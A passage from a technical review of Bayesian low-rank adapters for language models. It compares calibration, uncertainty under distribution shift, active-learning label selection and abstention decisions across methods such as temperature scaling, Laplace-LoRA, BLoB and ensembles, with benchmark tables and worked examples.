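| Temperature scaling | 91.40% | 0.293 | 0.138 | 0.031 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.25% | 0.545 | 0.151 | 0.066 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.60% | 0.459 | 0.141 | 0.058 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 91.90% | 0.317 | 0.158 | 0.093 |
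| BLoB | 90.80% | 0.299 | 0.135 | 0.028 |
| ScalaBL | 90.85% | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.035 |
| TFB | 91.05% | 0.441 | 0.142 | 0.049 |
| SG-LMC | 86.65% | 0.370 | 0.181 | 0.045 |
| RA-LMC | 92.05% | 0.264 | 0.125 | 0.030 |

The scores for the nine existing methods are close to those Samplawski and colleagues obtained for the same model and dataset. For example, they measured an NLL of 0.292 for temperature scaling and 0.294 for BLoB. Both teams used the same code, so the agreement shows that the results are repeatable but does not independently verify the implementations.

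RA-LMC has the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score. It correctly answers only about three more of the 500 test questions than the MLE point estimate. Its lead in NLL is more convincing, because the standard deviation across seeds was 0.005 for RA-LMC and 0.003 for temperature scaling. However, RA-LMC trains ten adapters for each seed, and Sahin and colleagues tuned its noise and gradient clipping on validation data, whereas the benchmark's settings for the other methods come from earlier papers.

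The ordinary ensemble also averages ten training runs, but its NLL was 0.459. RA-LMC's added noise is probably too small to explain the difference, which more likely arises because the robust gradients produce better individual adapters. An ensemble trained with the same gradients and no added noise would test this. A temperature-scaled ensemble would also be a useful baseline, since it would combine ten training runs with a correction for overconfidence.

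Small differences in ECE mean little here. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, random variation in the test questions gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive score. Suppose 400 of the 500 predictions fall in a bin with confidence 0.98, and the other 100 are spread evenly over four bins with confidence around 0.7. If every probability is correct, the expected ECE is about 0.02. BLoB (0.028), RA-LMC (0.030), temperature scaling (0.031) and ScalaBL (0.035) differ by less than this. Averaging over seeds does not remove the problem because every seed uses the same test questions.

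### Lower NLL with higher ECE

Compared with the point estimate, Laplace-LoRA roughly halved NLL, from 0.617 to 0.317, but increased ECE from 0.070 to 0.093. Underconfidence could produce this combination.

| Confidence on every question | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The underconfident model, with confidence 0.83, has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than the other model. But when it makes a mistake, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.057, compared with 0.003 for the more confident model. NLL penalises the more confident model's mistakes so heavily that the underconfident model scores better overall.

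NLL can also improve while a model stays overconfident. Suppose the model gets a question wrong, and the probability it gives the correct answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. That question's contribution to the total NLL falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model's confidence in its wrong answer could still be 0.999. A lower NLL and a higher ECE therefore don't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

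The table implies that at least 0.012 of Laplace-LoRA's ECE comes from underconfidence. A model's confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfident bins can contribute at most the error rate to the ECE. Laplace-LoRA's error rate was 0.081 and its ECE was 0.093, which leaves 0.093 − 0.081 = 0.012 that overconfidence cannot explain. The other 0.081 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

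Samplawski and colleagues' results for other models suggest that most of this calibration error came from underconfidence. On OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA with Qwen3-14B had an error rate of 0.053 and an ECE of 0.152. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 0.099 of the ECE, or about two thirds, came from underconfidence. On ARC-Easy, the same model answered 97.2% of questions correctly with an ECE of 0.408, so its average confidence was at most 0.62.

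Excess logit variance would cause this, since averaging over widely spread logits makes the probabilities more equal. Laplace-LoRA's ECE on ARC-Easy also grew steadily with model size, from 0.050 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.408 at 14 billion. Larger models have more adapter weights, most of which keep their prior variance, so a prior precision that is too low could make them more underconfident. Yang and colleagues got an ECE of only 0.054 on ARC-Easy with Llama 2, so the problem may be how the benchmark sets the prior precision rather than the Laplace approximation.

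A reliability diagram would show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The model is underconfident in bins above the line and overconfident in bins below it. The diagram should also give the number of questions in each bin, because most predictions on an easy dataset fall near the top of the confidence range. Average confidence minus accuracy is a simpler check, but overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others.

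### Are Bayesian adapters an expensive form of recalibration?

Samplawski and colleagues argue that, on datasets with little room for improvement, Bayesian adaptation becomes a "very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process". They consider it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature if the main goal is a well-calibrated classifier.

Temperature scaling needs one forward pass per prediction. The other methods need ten, except Laplace-LoRA, which instead needs much more memory. Training time is a smaller concern for most methods, since a typical run takes 5 to 20 minutes, but an ensemble multiplies that by the number of members.

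The main argument for Bayesian methods is that labelled examples may be too scarce to set any aside. In the RoBERTa-large experiments of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, 13 validation examples were too few to fit a temperature reliably, but with about 50, the fitted temperature matched a tuned posterior. A posterior may therefore have a clear advantage only in a narrow range of cases, at least on simple classification tasks.

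Cross-validation could narrow it further. One could train five adapters, each on a different 80% of the data, and fit a single temperature to their predictions on the questions each was not trained on. One could then apply that temperature to a sixth adapter trained on all the data. This takes six training runs but only one forward pass per prediction. The temperature might not be exactly right for the sixth adapter, which would differ slightly from the five used to fit it.

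Bayesian methods also have settings that someone must choose, such as BLoB's prior width and TFB's tolerance. The benchmark takes these values from papers that tested their methods on several of the same datasets, so the values may suit those datasets better than a new task. Laplace-LoRA can set its prior precision from the training data, which worked well for Yang and colleagues with 640 or more examples but failed badly for Kuśmierczyk and colleagues with 64.

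Some gains in calibration may come from parts of a method that are not Bayesian, such as the label smoothing in Bayesian-LoRA. A fair comparison would therefore include a point estimate trained with the same smoothing. Noise in the weights during training can also act as a regulariser and improve the mean of the weight distribution. One can separate this benefit from that of model averaging by making one prediction per question with BLoB's mean adapter and fitting a temperature.

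The evidence supports using temperature scaling first when the aim is calibrated probabilities on the training task and at least a few dozen representative validation questions are available. The case for Bayesian adapters is stronger when there are too few labeled questions to set some aside for validation, or when averaging or noisy training also improves accuracy, as it did on MathVerse. Samplawski and colleagues likewise conclude that Bayesian methods help most when the base model knows little about the task and the training set is small.

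### What held-out scores reveal about the posterior

A good held-out score is weak evidence that a method approximates the posterior well, and it cannot establish that a distribution over adapters has the right width. A temperature-scaled point estimate has no spread in the weights, yet it matches BLoB's NLL on OpenBookQA for most model sizes.

Poor scores can also have more than one cause. Laplace-LoRA is severely underconfident on ARC-Easy, so its combination of prior, likelihood and approximation predicts badly there. The Gaussian approximation could be much wider than the exact posterior, or the exact posterior could also be underconfident because the prior is too wide. Distinguishing these explanations requires a reference posterior computed with the same prior.

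One reason the usual scores miss so much is that they treat each question separately. Take the earlier example of three adapters with "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25, and suppose they give the same probabilities for a second, similar question. The average for either question is 0.60, and the probability that both answers are "yes" is

(0.95² + 0.60² + 0.25²) / 3 = 0.44.

If the draws are instead 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, the average is still 0.60 but the joint probability is 0.36, the same as for a point estimate that assigns 0.60 to each question. Under the wider distribution, the two answers tend to be the same because the same uncertain weights affect both.

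Scoring pairs or larger groups of answers jointly would test whether a method correctly predicts which of its errors are likely to occur together. NLL, the Brier score and ECE cannot detect this when computed one question at a time. A good joint score would still not prove that the method had found the exact posterior.

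## Uncertainty on shifted inputs and in choosing training data

Held-out questions test a posterior only on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. Training rules out adapters that get the training questions wrong, so the remaining adapters tend to agree on similar questions, but they can still disagree on other inputs. Suppose one adapter recognises a liver in a scan by its outline and another by its brightness. Both are right on clear scans but may give different answers when noise hides the outline. A good posterior includes both adapters, so disagreement between its draws should grow on inputs unlike the training data, as the exact posterior's variance does in linear regression. An approximation that is too narrow there would keep giving one confident answer, even though its held-out scores might be good.

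Papers report three different properties of uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. The first is detection, where unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The second is calibration under shift, where the model's probabilities still match its accuracy. The third is error ranking, where wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every familiar answer and 0.4 to every unfamiliar one. Its detection and calibration are perfect, but its confidence does not distinguish right from wrong answers among the unfamiliar questions. If it instead assigned 0.8 to every right answer and 0.7 to every wrong one, its error ranking would be perfect, but its average confidence on the unfamiliar questions would be 0.74, compared with an accuracy of 0.40.

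### Medical images with added noise

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on clean images from SLAKE, the set of yes/no questions about medical scans, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. The standard deviation of the noise doubled at each step from 1 to 128, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They evaluated each of four training runs ten times to average out the randomness of the noise.

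Accuracy and NLL became much worse for every method as the noise grew. At the highest noise level, the point estimates still had low average entropy on their wrong answers, so they were often confidently wrong. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy on theirs, but temperature scaling was again competitive. The broad pattern was the same for adapter ranks from 4 to 32.

Temperature scaling can do well here without any distribution over the weights. If a point estimate puts the logit of one of two answers 4 above the other, that answer has a probability of 0.98 and the entropy is 0.09. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 lowers the probability to 0.73 and raises the entropy to 0.58. A temperature fitted on clean images rescales the logits of every prediction in this way, including predictions on noisy images.

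The measure also excludes correct answers. A model that assigned 50% to each of the two answers on every image would have the highest possible entropy on its mistakes, but its entropy would be just as high when it was right. Comparing the mutual information for clean and noisy versions of the same image would test the posterior more directly.

### Logic circuits in a different format

Circuit Logic, the true-or-false task on Boolean circuits, can show a circuit as a drawing in text characters or as an equivalent formula, so the format can change while the reasoning stays the same. Samplawski and colleagues trained models on 10,000 examples in one format and tested them on the other. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, which scored 81–85% when the training and test formats were the same.

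| Method | Circuit to formula: accuracy | ECE | NLL | Formula to circuit: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.660 | 0.182 | 0.554 | 0.613 | 0.266 | 0.773 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.660 | 0.179 | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.293 | 0.848 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.781 | 0.159 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.249 | 0.705 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.658 | 0.183 | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.238 | 0.703 |
| BLoB | 0.803 | 0.124 | 0.470 | 0.625 | 0.214 | 0.676 |
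| ScalaBL | 0.784 | 0.126 | 0.477 | 0.614 | 0.222 | 0.674 |
| TFB | 0.626 | 0.035 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.064 | 0.650 |

Temperature scaling made the probabilities worse when the inputs shifted from formulas to circuits. The point estimate was already well calibrated on formulas, with an ECE of 0.025, and the fitted temperature was probably slightly below 1. This sharpened the predictions a little, which helped on formulas but hurt on circuits, where the model was badly overconfident.

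The Bayesian methods did better in this direction without learning much about the circuits. Only TFB beat the NLL of 0.667 that would come from always giving the more common answer a probability of 0.613.

On the shift from circuits to formulas, TFB had by far the lowest ECE but the highest NLL. Its NLL was 0.640, only slightly better than the 0.661 it would get by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy, 0.626.

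BLoB's large gain in accuracy from circuits to formulas did not hold at other model sizes. With 1.7 billion weights, BLoB scored 66.4% and the point estimate 78.4%. With 8 billion, they were almost level, at 83.0% and 82.3%. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that models generalise well from circuits to formulas but not from formulas to circuits. That fits their results for 0.6 and 8 billion weights better than those for 4 billion, where the point estimate lost 19 percentage points. From formulas to circuits, the harder direction, BLoB's best result was at 8 billion weights, with 74.0% accuracy against 64.5% for the point estimate. Its NLL was also lower (0.583 against 0.624), but its ECE was higher.

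### Questions on other subjects

An older test uses science questions from OpenBookQA for training and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, for evaluation. Samplawski and colleagues consider it a poor test of shift because accuracy depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. It is still useful for comparing the methods' confidence, since their accuracy is similar. The table gives NLL for Qwen3-14B on a version of MMLU with known errors corrected.

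| Method | OpenBookQA | Biology | Computer science | Chemistry | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.281 | 0.555 | 1.167 | 1.477 | 1.519 | 1.556 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.725 | 0.832 | 0.750 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.131 | 0.261 | 0.701 | 0.736 | 0.827 | 0.866 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.276 | 0.386 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.863 | 0.764 |
| BLoB | 0.159 | 0.306 | 0.840 | 1.082 | 1.131 | 1.108 |
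| ScalaBL | 0.134 | 0.236 | 0.692 | 0.753 | 0.909 | 0.885 |

BLoB and temperature scaling perform equally well on OpenBookQA, but BLoB is much worse on physics. One would expect the opposite if BLoB's draws disagreed more on unfamiliar subjects. Across the five model sizes and five subjects, temperature scaling had the lowest NLL in 13 of 25 cases, and in 11 of the 15 cases where the model had at least 4 billion weights. It was still far from perfectly calibrated on physics. For the 14-billion-weight model, its ECE rose from 0.031 on OpenBookQA to 0.138 on physics, though the point estimate's ECE rose more, from 0.046 to 0.274.

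Laplace-LoRA has almost the worst score on OpenBookQA but nearly the best on physics. Its underconfidence worsens its score on OpenBookQA, but similarly low confidence is appropriate on physics, where its accuracy was only 68%. A model can therefore score well under shift by having low confidence everywhere, without being more uncertain on unfamiliar questions.

Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with Llama 2, and their method, Bayesian-LoRA, did best on some subjects. On law, where every method was right on 36–38% of questions, ECE was 35.2% for the point estimate, 25.3% for BLoB, 23.9% for Laplace-LoRA, 22.7% for temperature scaling and 16.5% for Bayesian-LoRA. On engineering, ECE was 12.8% for Laplace-LoRA, 16.1% for temperature scaling and 20.4% for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling's ECE on law had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across seeds, so its rank relative to BLoB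 and Laplace-LoRA is uncertain. Bayesian-LoRA's advantage on law may come from its label smoothing rather than its posterior.

ECE on OpenBookQA itself did not predict this order. Bayesian-LoRA's was 5.7%, worse than BLoB's 3.8% and Laplace-LoRA's 3.5%. A Laplace approximation restricted to the last layer had an ECE of 5.4% on OpenBookQA but 33.6% on law, close to the point estimate's. That would make sense if most of the useful spread on unfamiliar inputs comes from earlier layers. However, its NLL on law was lower than full Laplace-LoRA's (1.49 against 1.68), so which version is better depends on whether they are compared by ECE or NLL.

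### Mutual information as a detector

Balabanov and Linander (2024) measured disagreement between draws directly, which none of the work above did, using ensembles of five adapters on Mistral-7B. They trained separate ensembles on three question sets: CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday reasoning, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU. They used AUROC to measure how well mutual information separated held-out questions on the training subject from questions on the other two.

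Members of the ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA disagreed more about MMLU questions than about CommonsenseQA questions, as expected, but the difference was far from enough to separate the two datasets completely. MMLU science questions were easier to distinguish from CommonsenseQA than social-science questions were. The ensemble trained on MMLU science did worse than chance at detecting subjects it had not been trained on, because its members disagreed less about those subjects than about new science questions.

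Balabanov and Linander suggest that the science questions are too hard for the model to learn the right features, while it retains its pretrained knowledge of the other subjects. If so, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates may be correct. In these tests, "unfamiliar" means absent from the fine-tuning data, but a pretrained model may have learned more about an absent subject than about the one it was fine-tuned on. The MMLU training sets were also small, and the adapters overfitted them quickly.

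Mutual information also changed during training. On CommonsenseQA, validation loss was lowest after three epochs, and by the sixth, the ensemble members had become more confident in different answers. A detector built from an ensemble therefore depends on when training stops, unlike one based on the exact posterior.

Later work reports better detection on easier comparisons. Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with their constrained UΣVᵀ adapters on short film-review sentences from SST-2. They then tested detection on internet newsgroup posts, which are clearly unfamiliar, and on longer IMDB film reviews, which are harder to tell apart from the training data. The table gives AUROC with predictive entropy as the score.

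| Method | Newsgroup posts | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.841 | 0.623 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.892 | 0.694 |
| Projected Gaussian | 0.901 | 0.712 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.921 | 0.738 |
| Constrained adapters | 0.934 | 0.761 |

The projected Gaussian is the alternative they argue against. For the constrained adapters, using mutual information instead of entropy raised the newsgroup score from 0.934 to 0.941. This is at most a small advantage, since the entropy score's standard deviation across seeds was 0.005. Even the point estimate's entropy reached 0.841. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, by contrast, found that mutual information could detect another task well or do worse than chance, depending on how they set the prior.

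SST-2 and IMDB both involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, so a high detection score in the IMDB comparison is not necessarily an advantage. If the model classifies IMDB reviews accurately, its uncertainty about them should be low.

### Does a larger rise mean a better posterior?

Shihab and colleagues also measured the epistemic share of the total entropy, which is the mutual information divided by the entropy of the averaged prediction. They trained on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and tested on SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. The epistemic share rose from 28% on MNLI to 41% on SNLI, and from 22% to 31% with the projected Gaussian. In a summarisation task, the share for the constrained adapters rose from 35% to 58% on news articles from a different period.

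They conclude that the projected Gaussian underestimates epistemic uncertainty under shift. The rise is in the right direction for both methods, but its size cannot show which is closer to the exact posterior, because nobody knows the exact posterior's share. In the linear example with two correlated weights, the exact variance was 0.1 on familiar inputs and 1.9 on unfamiliar ones. An approximation with variances of 0.1 and 5 would show a larger rise but overestimate the variance on unfamiliar inputs.

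Most of the difference could also come from a wider spread everywhere. The share rose by similar proportions of its starting value, 46% for the constrained adapters and 41% for the projected Gaussian. When the draws are close together, mutual information is roughly proportional to predictive variance. If the averaged predictions hardly changed, adjusting one scale to raise the projected Gaussian's predictive variance by 27% would therefore give shares of about 28% and 39%, recovering most of the reported advantage.

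Shihab and colleagues' explanation for the low epistemic share is inconsistent with their own theorem that projection inflates the variance of the weights. They argue that the theorem predicts a low share because the inflated variance carries no real epistemic signal. But mutual information includes any disagreement between draws, whatever its source, so extra variance would normally raise the share unless it lies in directions that don't affect the predictions.

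A reference posterior for the linearised outputs could settle the matter by giving the exact share on both datasets under the same prior.

### Ranking wrong answers

Detecting that a question is unfamiliar does not show whether the model answered it correctly. When Balabanov and Linander tested their CommonsenseQA ensemble on MMLU science, many of the wrong answers had high entropy and low mutual information, meaning that the members made similar predictions and none strongly favored one answer. Total entropy would therefore flag mistakes that mutual information would miss.

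For error ranking, AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, rather than unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. On SNLI, Shihab and colleagues report 0.712 for the point estimate, 0.768 for Laplace-LoRA, 0.779 for the projected Gaussian, 0.801 for an ensemble of five and 0.821 for their constrained adapters. However, they report the same 0.821, with the same standard deviation, for familiar MNLI questions. A point estimate with the same constraints also scores 0.731 on both datasets. Two methods are unlikely to both have identical scores across two datasets, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. If so, the paper does not show whether ranking got worse under shift.

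They leave temperature scaling out of this comparison because, they argue, it gives no uncertainty for individual examples. But a temperature-scaled model still has a confidence for each answer. With two possible answers, scaling keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the ranking score equals the point estimate's. With the three answers in SNLI, the order can change, though probably not by much. Temperature scaling can therefore repair calibration with little effect on error ranking.

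### Buying labels by mutual information

Active learning uses uncertainty to choose which training examples to label. Mutual information is useful here because it estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the weights. Suppose every adapter gives each of four answers a probability of 25%. The entropy is 1.386, the highest possible, but the mutual information is zero. On a second question, half the adapters are certain of A and the other half of B, so the entropy and the mutual information are both 0.693. Selecting by entropy would favor the first question, while selecting by mutual information would favor the second, whose label would show which half of the adapters is wrong.

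Samplawski and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-weight vision-language model on SymbolicRegressionQA, the task of matching curves to equations. They treated the 10,000 training questions as unlabelled and started with ten labels chosen at random. In each round they:

1. trained a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on the labels bought so far;
2. drew 1,000 unlabelled questions at random and computed the model's uncertainty about each;
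3. bought labels for the ten most uncertain questions.

The Bayesian methods chose by mutual information. The point estimates and temperature scaling chose by entropy.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved better NLL than the methods without a posterior. ScalaBL did best, followed by ensembles and TFB, and BLoB was about level with dropout. This order is very different from the calibration ranking. With all 10,000 labels, ScalaBL and the ensemble had the worst NLLs of the nine methods, while Laplace-LoRA, at 0.093, was close to the best.

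The amount of training data is an obvious reason for the change, and Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's few random quantities usefully constrain it when labels are scarce. But scarcity may not fully explain how the methods rank. With 160 Winogrande examples, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL of the Bayesian methods, and TFB and ensembles had some of the highest.

Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because a handful of examples gives a bad estimate of the curvature. The prior precision may matter even more, because with only ten labels, almost all of the disagreement used for the first choice of new examples to label comes from the prior.

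Better NLL in this experiment does not establish that mutual information chose better questions, because each method both selected the data and made the final predictions. A method that copes well with little data would look good even if it selected questions at random. To separate these effects, one could run every method with randomly selected questions, and train one fixed method on the questions that each of the others selected. Samplawski and colleagues describe neither comparison. If the temperature-scaling baseline set its temperature using the dataset's 1,000 validation questions, it also used as many extra labels as 100 rounds of selection would have provided.

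Mutual information is also a less reliable guide to a label's usefulness when ten labels are bought at once. The rule scores each question separately, so it can select ten similar plots about which the adapters disagree for the same reason. The first label might resolve most of that disagreement, leaving the other nine to add very little. Avoiding this requires computing the mutual information between the weights and all ten answers together, which depends on how the draws' predictions vary jointly across questions.

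## Using the uncertainty to decide when to abstain

Active learning uses uncertainty to choose which examples to label. A deployed model can also use it to answer only the questions it is likely to get right and leave the rest to a person. A posterior helps with this only if it improves the choice of which questions to decline, which a good NLL or ECE does not guarantee.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, declining costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Declining always costs c, so the model should answer when 1 − p is at most c, that is, when

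p ≥ 1 − c.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this kind of rule to Chow, who derived it in 1970. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, the threshold for answering is a 0.8 chance of being right. An answer with a 0.85 chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.15, so it is worth giving. At a 0.73 chance, the expected loss rises to 0.27, so declining is better.

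In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as a reward. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and declining earns nothing, so answering has an expected reward of p − τ. With τ = 1 − c, each reward is c minus Chow's cost, so the two versions always give the same decision.

The abstention rule depends on how likely the answer is to be right, whatever the source of the uncertainty. In the earlier three-adapter example, the average probability of "yes" was 0.60 in both rows, so the model should answer both questions or abstain on both, even though the mutual information was far higher in one. Mutual information becomes useful when the model can do something besides answer or abstain, such as look something up. A lookup might settle a question on which the adapters disagree, but it is less likely to help with one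 that has several reasonable answers.

### Ranking the answers

Chow's rule requires an accurate probability for each question, but ECE only compares averages. A model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but it can only answer all the questions or decline them all. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c = 0.2, it declines them all, for an average loss of 0.20. The same model could be right on 95% of one half of the questions and 45% of the other. A model that could tell the halves apart would answer the first and decline the second, for an average loss of (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125.

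*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that a filter that abstains on low-confidence inputs is only as good as its ranking of inputs by likely correctness. The risk-coverage curve measures the quality of this ranking. It plots the error rate among answers above each confidence threshold against the fraction of questions answered. If the ranking is informative, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer questions. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a flat curve at 30%, because any subset it picks is random.

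The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. For N questions, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as

AURC = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to 0.197. A random order would average 0.40 and a perfect one 0.13. The perfect order does not reach zero because the two wrong answers still count once the model answers everything, so AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. To remove most of that dependence, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, report the excess over a perfect ranking.

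Confident mistakes increase the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) the most. When five answers are ranked from most to least confident, a wrong answer in first place adds 0.457 to the AURC because it counts towards all five error rates, while one in last place adds 0.04. A user who needs the model to answer 90% of questions may care little about its error rate when it answers only a few, so the error rate at a 90% answer rate is more informative for them.

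### What underdispersion does to the decision

For a yes/no question, Laplace-LoRA gives the logit a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. A standard approximation to the averaged probability of "yes" is

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

The table applies it to three questions. The exact variance is the variance under the exact posterior, and the next column of probabilities uses a tenth of that variance.

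| Question | Mean logit | Exact variance | Probability, exact variance | Probability, a tenth of the variance | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Third | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With c = 0.2, a model using the exact posterior answers the first and third questions and abstains on the second. The underdispersed approximation gives the second question a probability of 0.85, so the model answers it, as it does with the point estimate. If the exact posterior's probabilities match the true frequencies, answering the second question has an expected loss of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for abstaining.

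A tenfold error is plausible, since the mean-field fit in the two-weight regression had a tenth of the exact variance for inputs at right angles to the training data. A smaller error would also be enough to make the model answer the second question. With a mean logit of 2, the predicted probability falls below the 0.8 threshold only when the variance exceeds about 2.75, which rules out any approximation with less than roughly a third of the exact variance. Conversely, if an overdispersed approximation overstated the first question's variance by a factor of six, the model would decline a question it should answer.

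Underdispersion also changes the ranking of the questions, which moving the threshold cannot correct. The second question ranks last under the exact posterior, but with a tenth of the variance it ranks above the third. A user who chose to answer two of the three questions would therefore pick the wrong two.

### Why one temperature cannot reorder yes/no answers

Temperature scaling changes a point estimate's confidence in a yes/no answer from sigmoid(|m|) to sigmoid(|m|/T). This keeps the answers in the same order, as in the error-ranking tests, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same, but it changes how many answers clear a fixed threshold. For the first two questions in the table, a temperature of about 1.5 gives each a confidence of 0.79, which is correct on average. The model then declines both, although the first was worth answering.

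Model averaging divides each logit by its own factor, √(1 + πv/8), which acts like a separate temperature for every question, so it can move the second question below the third. Under this approximation it never changes the answer, because the sign of m stays the same. Any benefit of Laplace-LoRA to a yes/no model that abstains must therefore come from better choices about which questions to decline. The reordering helps only if the variances are informative, and would make the ranking worse if they were mostly noise.

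When questions have three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change how they rank by confidence. Take one question with logits of 2, 0 and 0, and another with logits of 1.2, 0 and −10. Their confidences are 0.79 and 0.77. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.58 and 0.64, because the first question has two plausible alternatives and the second has one. A risk-coverage comparison on multiple-choice questions should therefore include temperature scaling as a baseline.

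### Direct tests of weight posteriors

The simplest baseline for testing an abstention method is softmax response, which ranks answers by the highest probability in a single model's output. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes it as a strong signal even though nobody designed it for abstention.

Few studies have compared a posterior over a language model's weights with this baseline. No study seems to have compared Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, SWAG-LoRA and adapter ensembles on risk-coverage curves. Samplawski and colleagues include a decision task in their benchmark, but it involves choosing which labels to acquire, not when to abstain. Doyle and colleagues found that averaging ten draws from BayesLoRA, instead of using its mean adapter, lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge from 30.7% to 17.5%. Reducing confidence across all answers could produce that result without improving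 how confidence ranks them.

The closest to a direct test is a small experiment in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (Di Sipio, 2025), which fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on CommonsenseQA with adapters in its last two layers. The experiment kept three of each question's five answer options and compared the point estimate with an average over 30 draws from a Laplace approximation. Accuracy rose with both methods as the model answered fewer questions, and it stayed slightly higher with the Laplace approximation. Di Sipio does not quantify the gain.

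This is weak evidence about adapter posteriors. The paper's introduction describes a posterior over the adapter and the classification head, but according to its method section, only the head was random. The experiment therefore left out the adapters' uncertainty, which can account for most of the logit variance in Laplace-LoRA. The approximation also kept only the diagonal of the curvature.

In another experiment, Di Sipio used a much better posterior, freezing DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and sampling about 7,000 weights in a new head with HMC. Accuracy again rose as the model declined more questions. However, the dataset had only 30 questions, and the experiment included no point estimate for comparison.

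Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested abstention on generated text, where two outputs can differ in wording but mean the same thing. They draw several models from an approximate posterior learned by variational inference and generate several outputs from each. A utility function u(y, y′) measures how similar two outputs are. The method returns the output y′ with the highest average utility,

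U(y′) = E_θ [ Σ_y p(y | x, θ) u(y, y′) ],

and declines when even the best output has a low score. If u is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, U(y′) is the averaged probability of y′, so choosing by U and applying a threshold reduces to Chow's rule with model averaging.

They found that this score is useful for deciding when to abstain. Output quality also improved as the sampled models' predictions became more diverse, which suggests that the method would help much less if the posterior had too little spread. The finding is about text generation, so it does not show whether Laplace-LoRA or BLoB outperforms softmax response on questions with fixed answers.

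*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) treats hidden activations, rather than weights, as random. A controller uses measures such as mutual information to choose between predicting directly, averaging additional random passes, using retrieval-style support and abstaining. It achieved a positive trade-off between quality and cost. The experiment used a small model with frozen GPT-2 word embeddings and 1% of a dataset of writing prompts. Because the controller had several actions, the overall result does not isolate the value of abstaining.

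Shihab and colleagues reported better error-ranking scores for Laplace-LoRA and an ensemble than for a point estimate. These scores offer some further support for adapters, subject to the doubts about duplicated figures. A convincing test would plot the full curves for each method's averaged prediction, its mean adapter and a temperature-scaled version of that adapter, using several seeds and both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

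### Indirect evidence: the limits of entropy scores

Other recent work on abstention uses no posterior over adapter weights, so it is only indirectly relevant to Bayesian adapters. Much of it concerns entropy. Semantic entropy, for example, is computed by sampling several answers from one fixed model, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups.

Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. Training the probe requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

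| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
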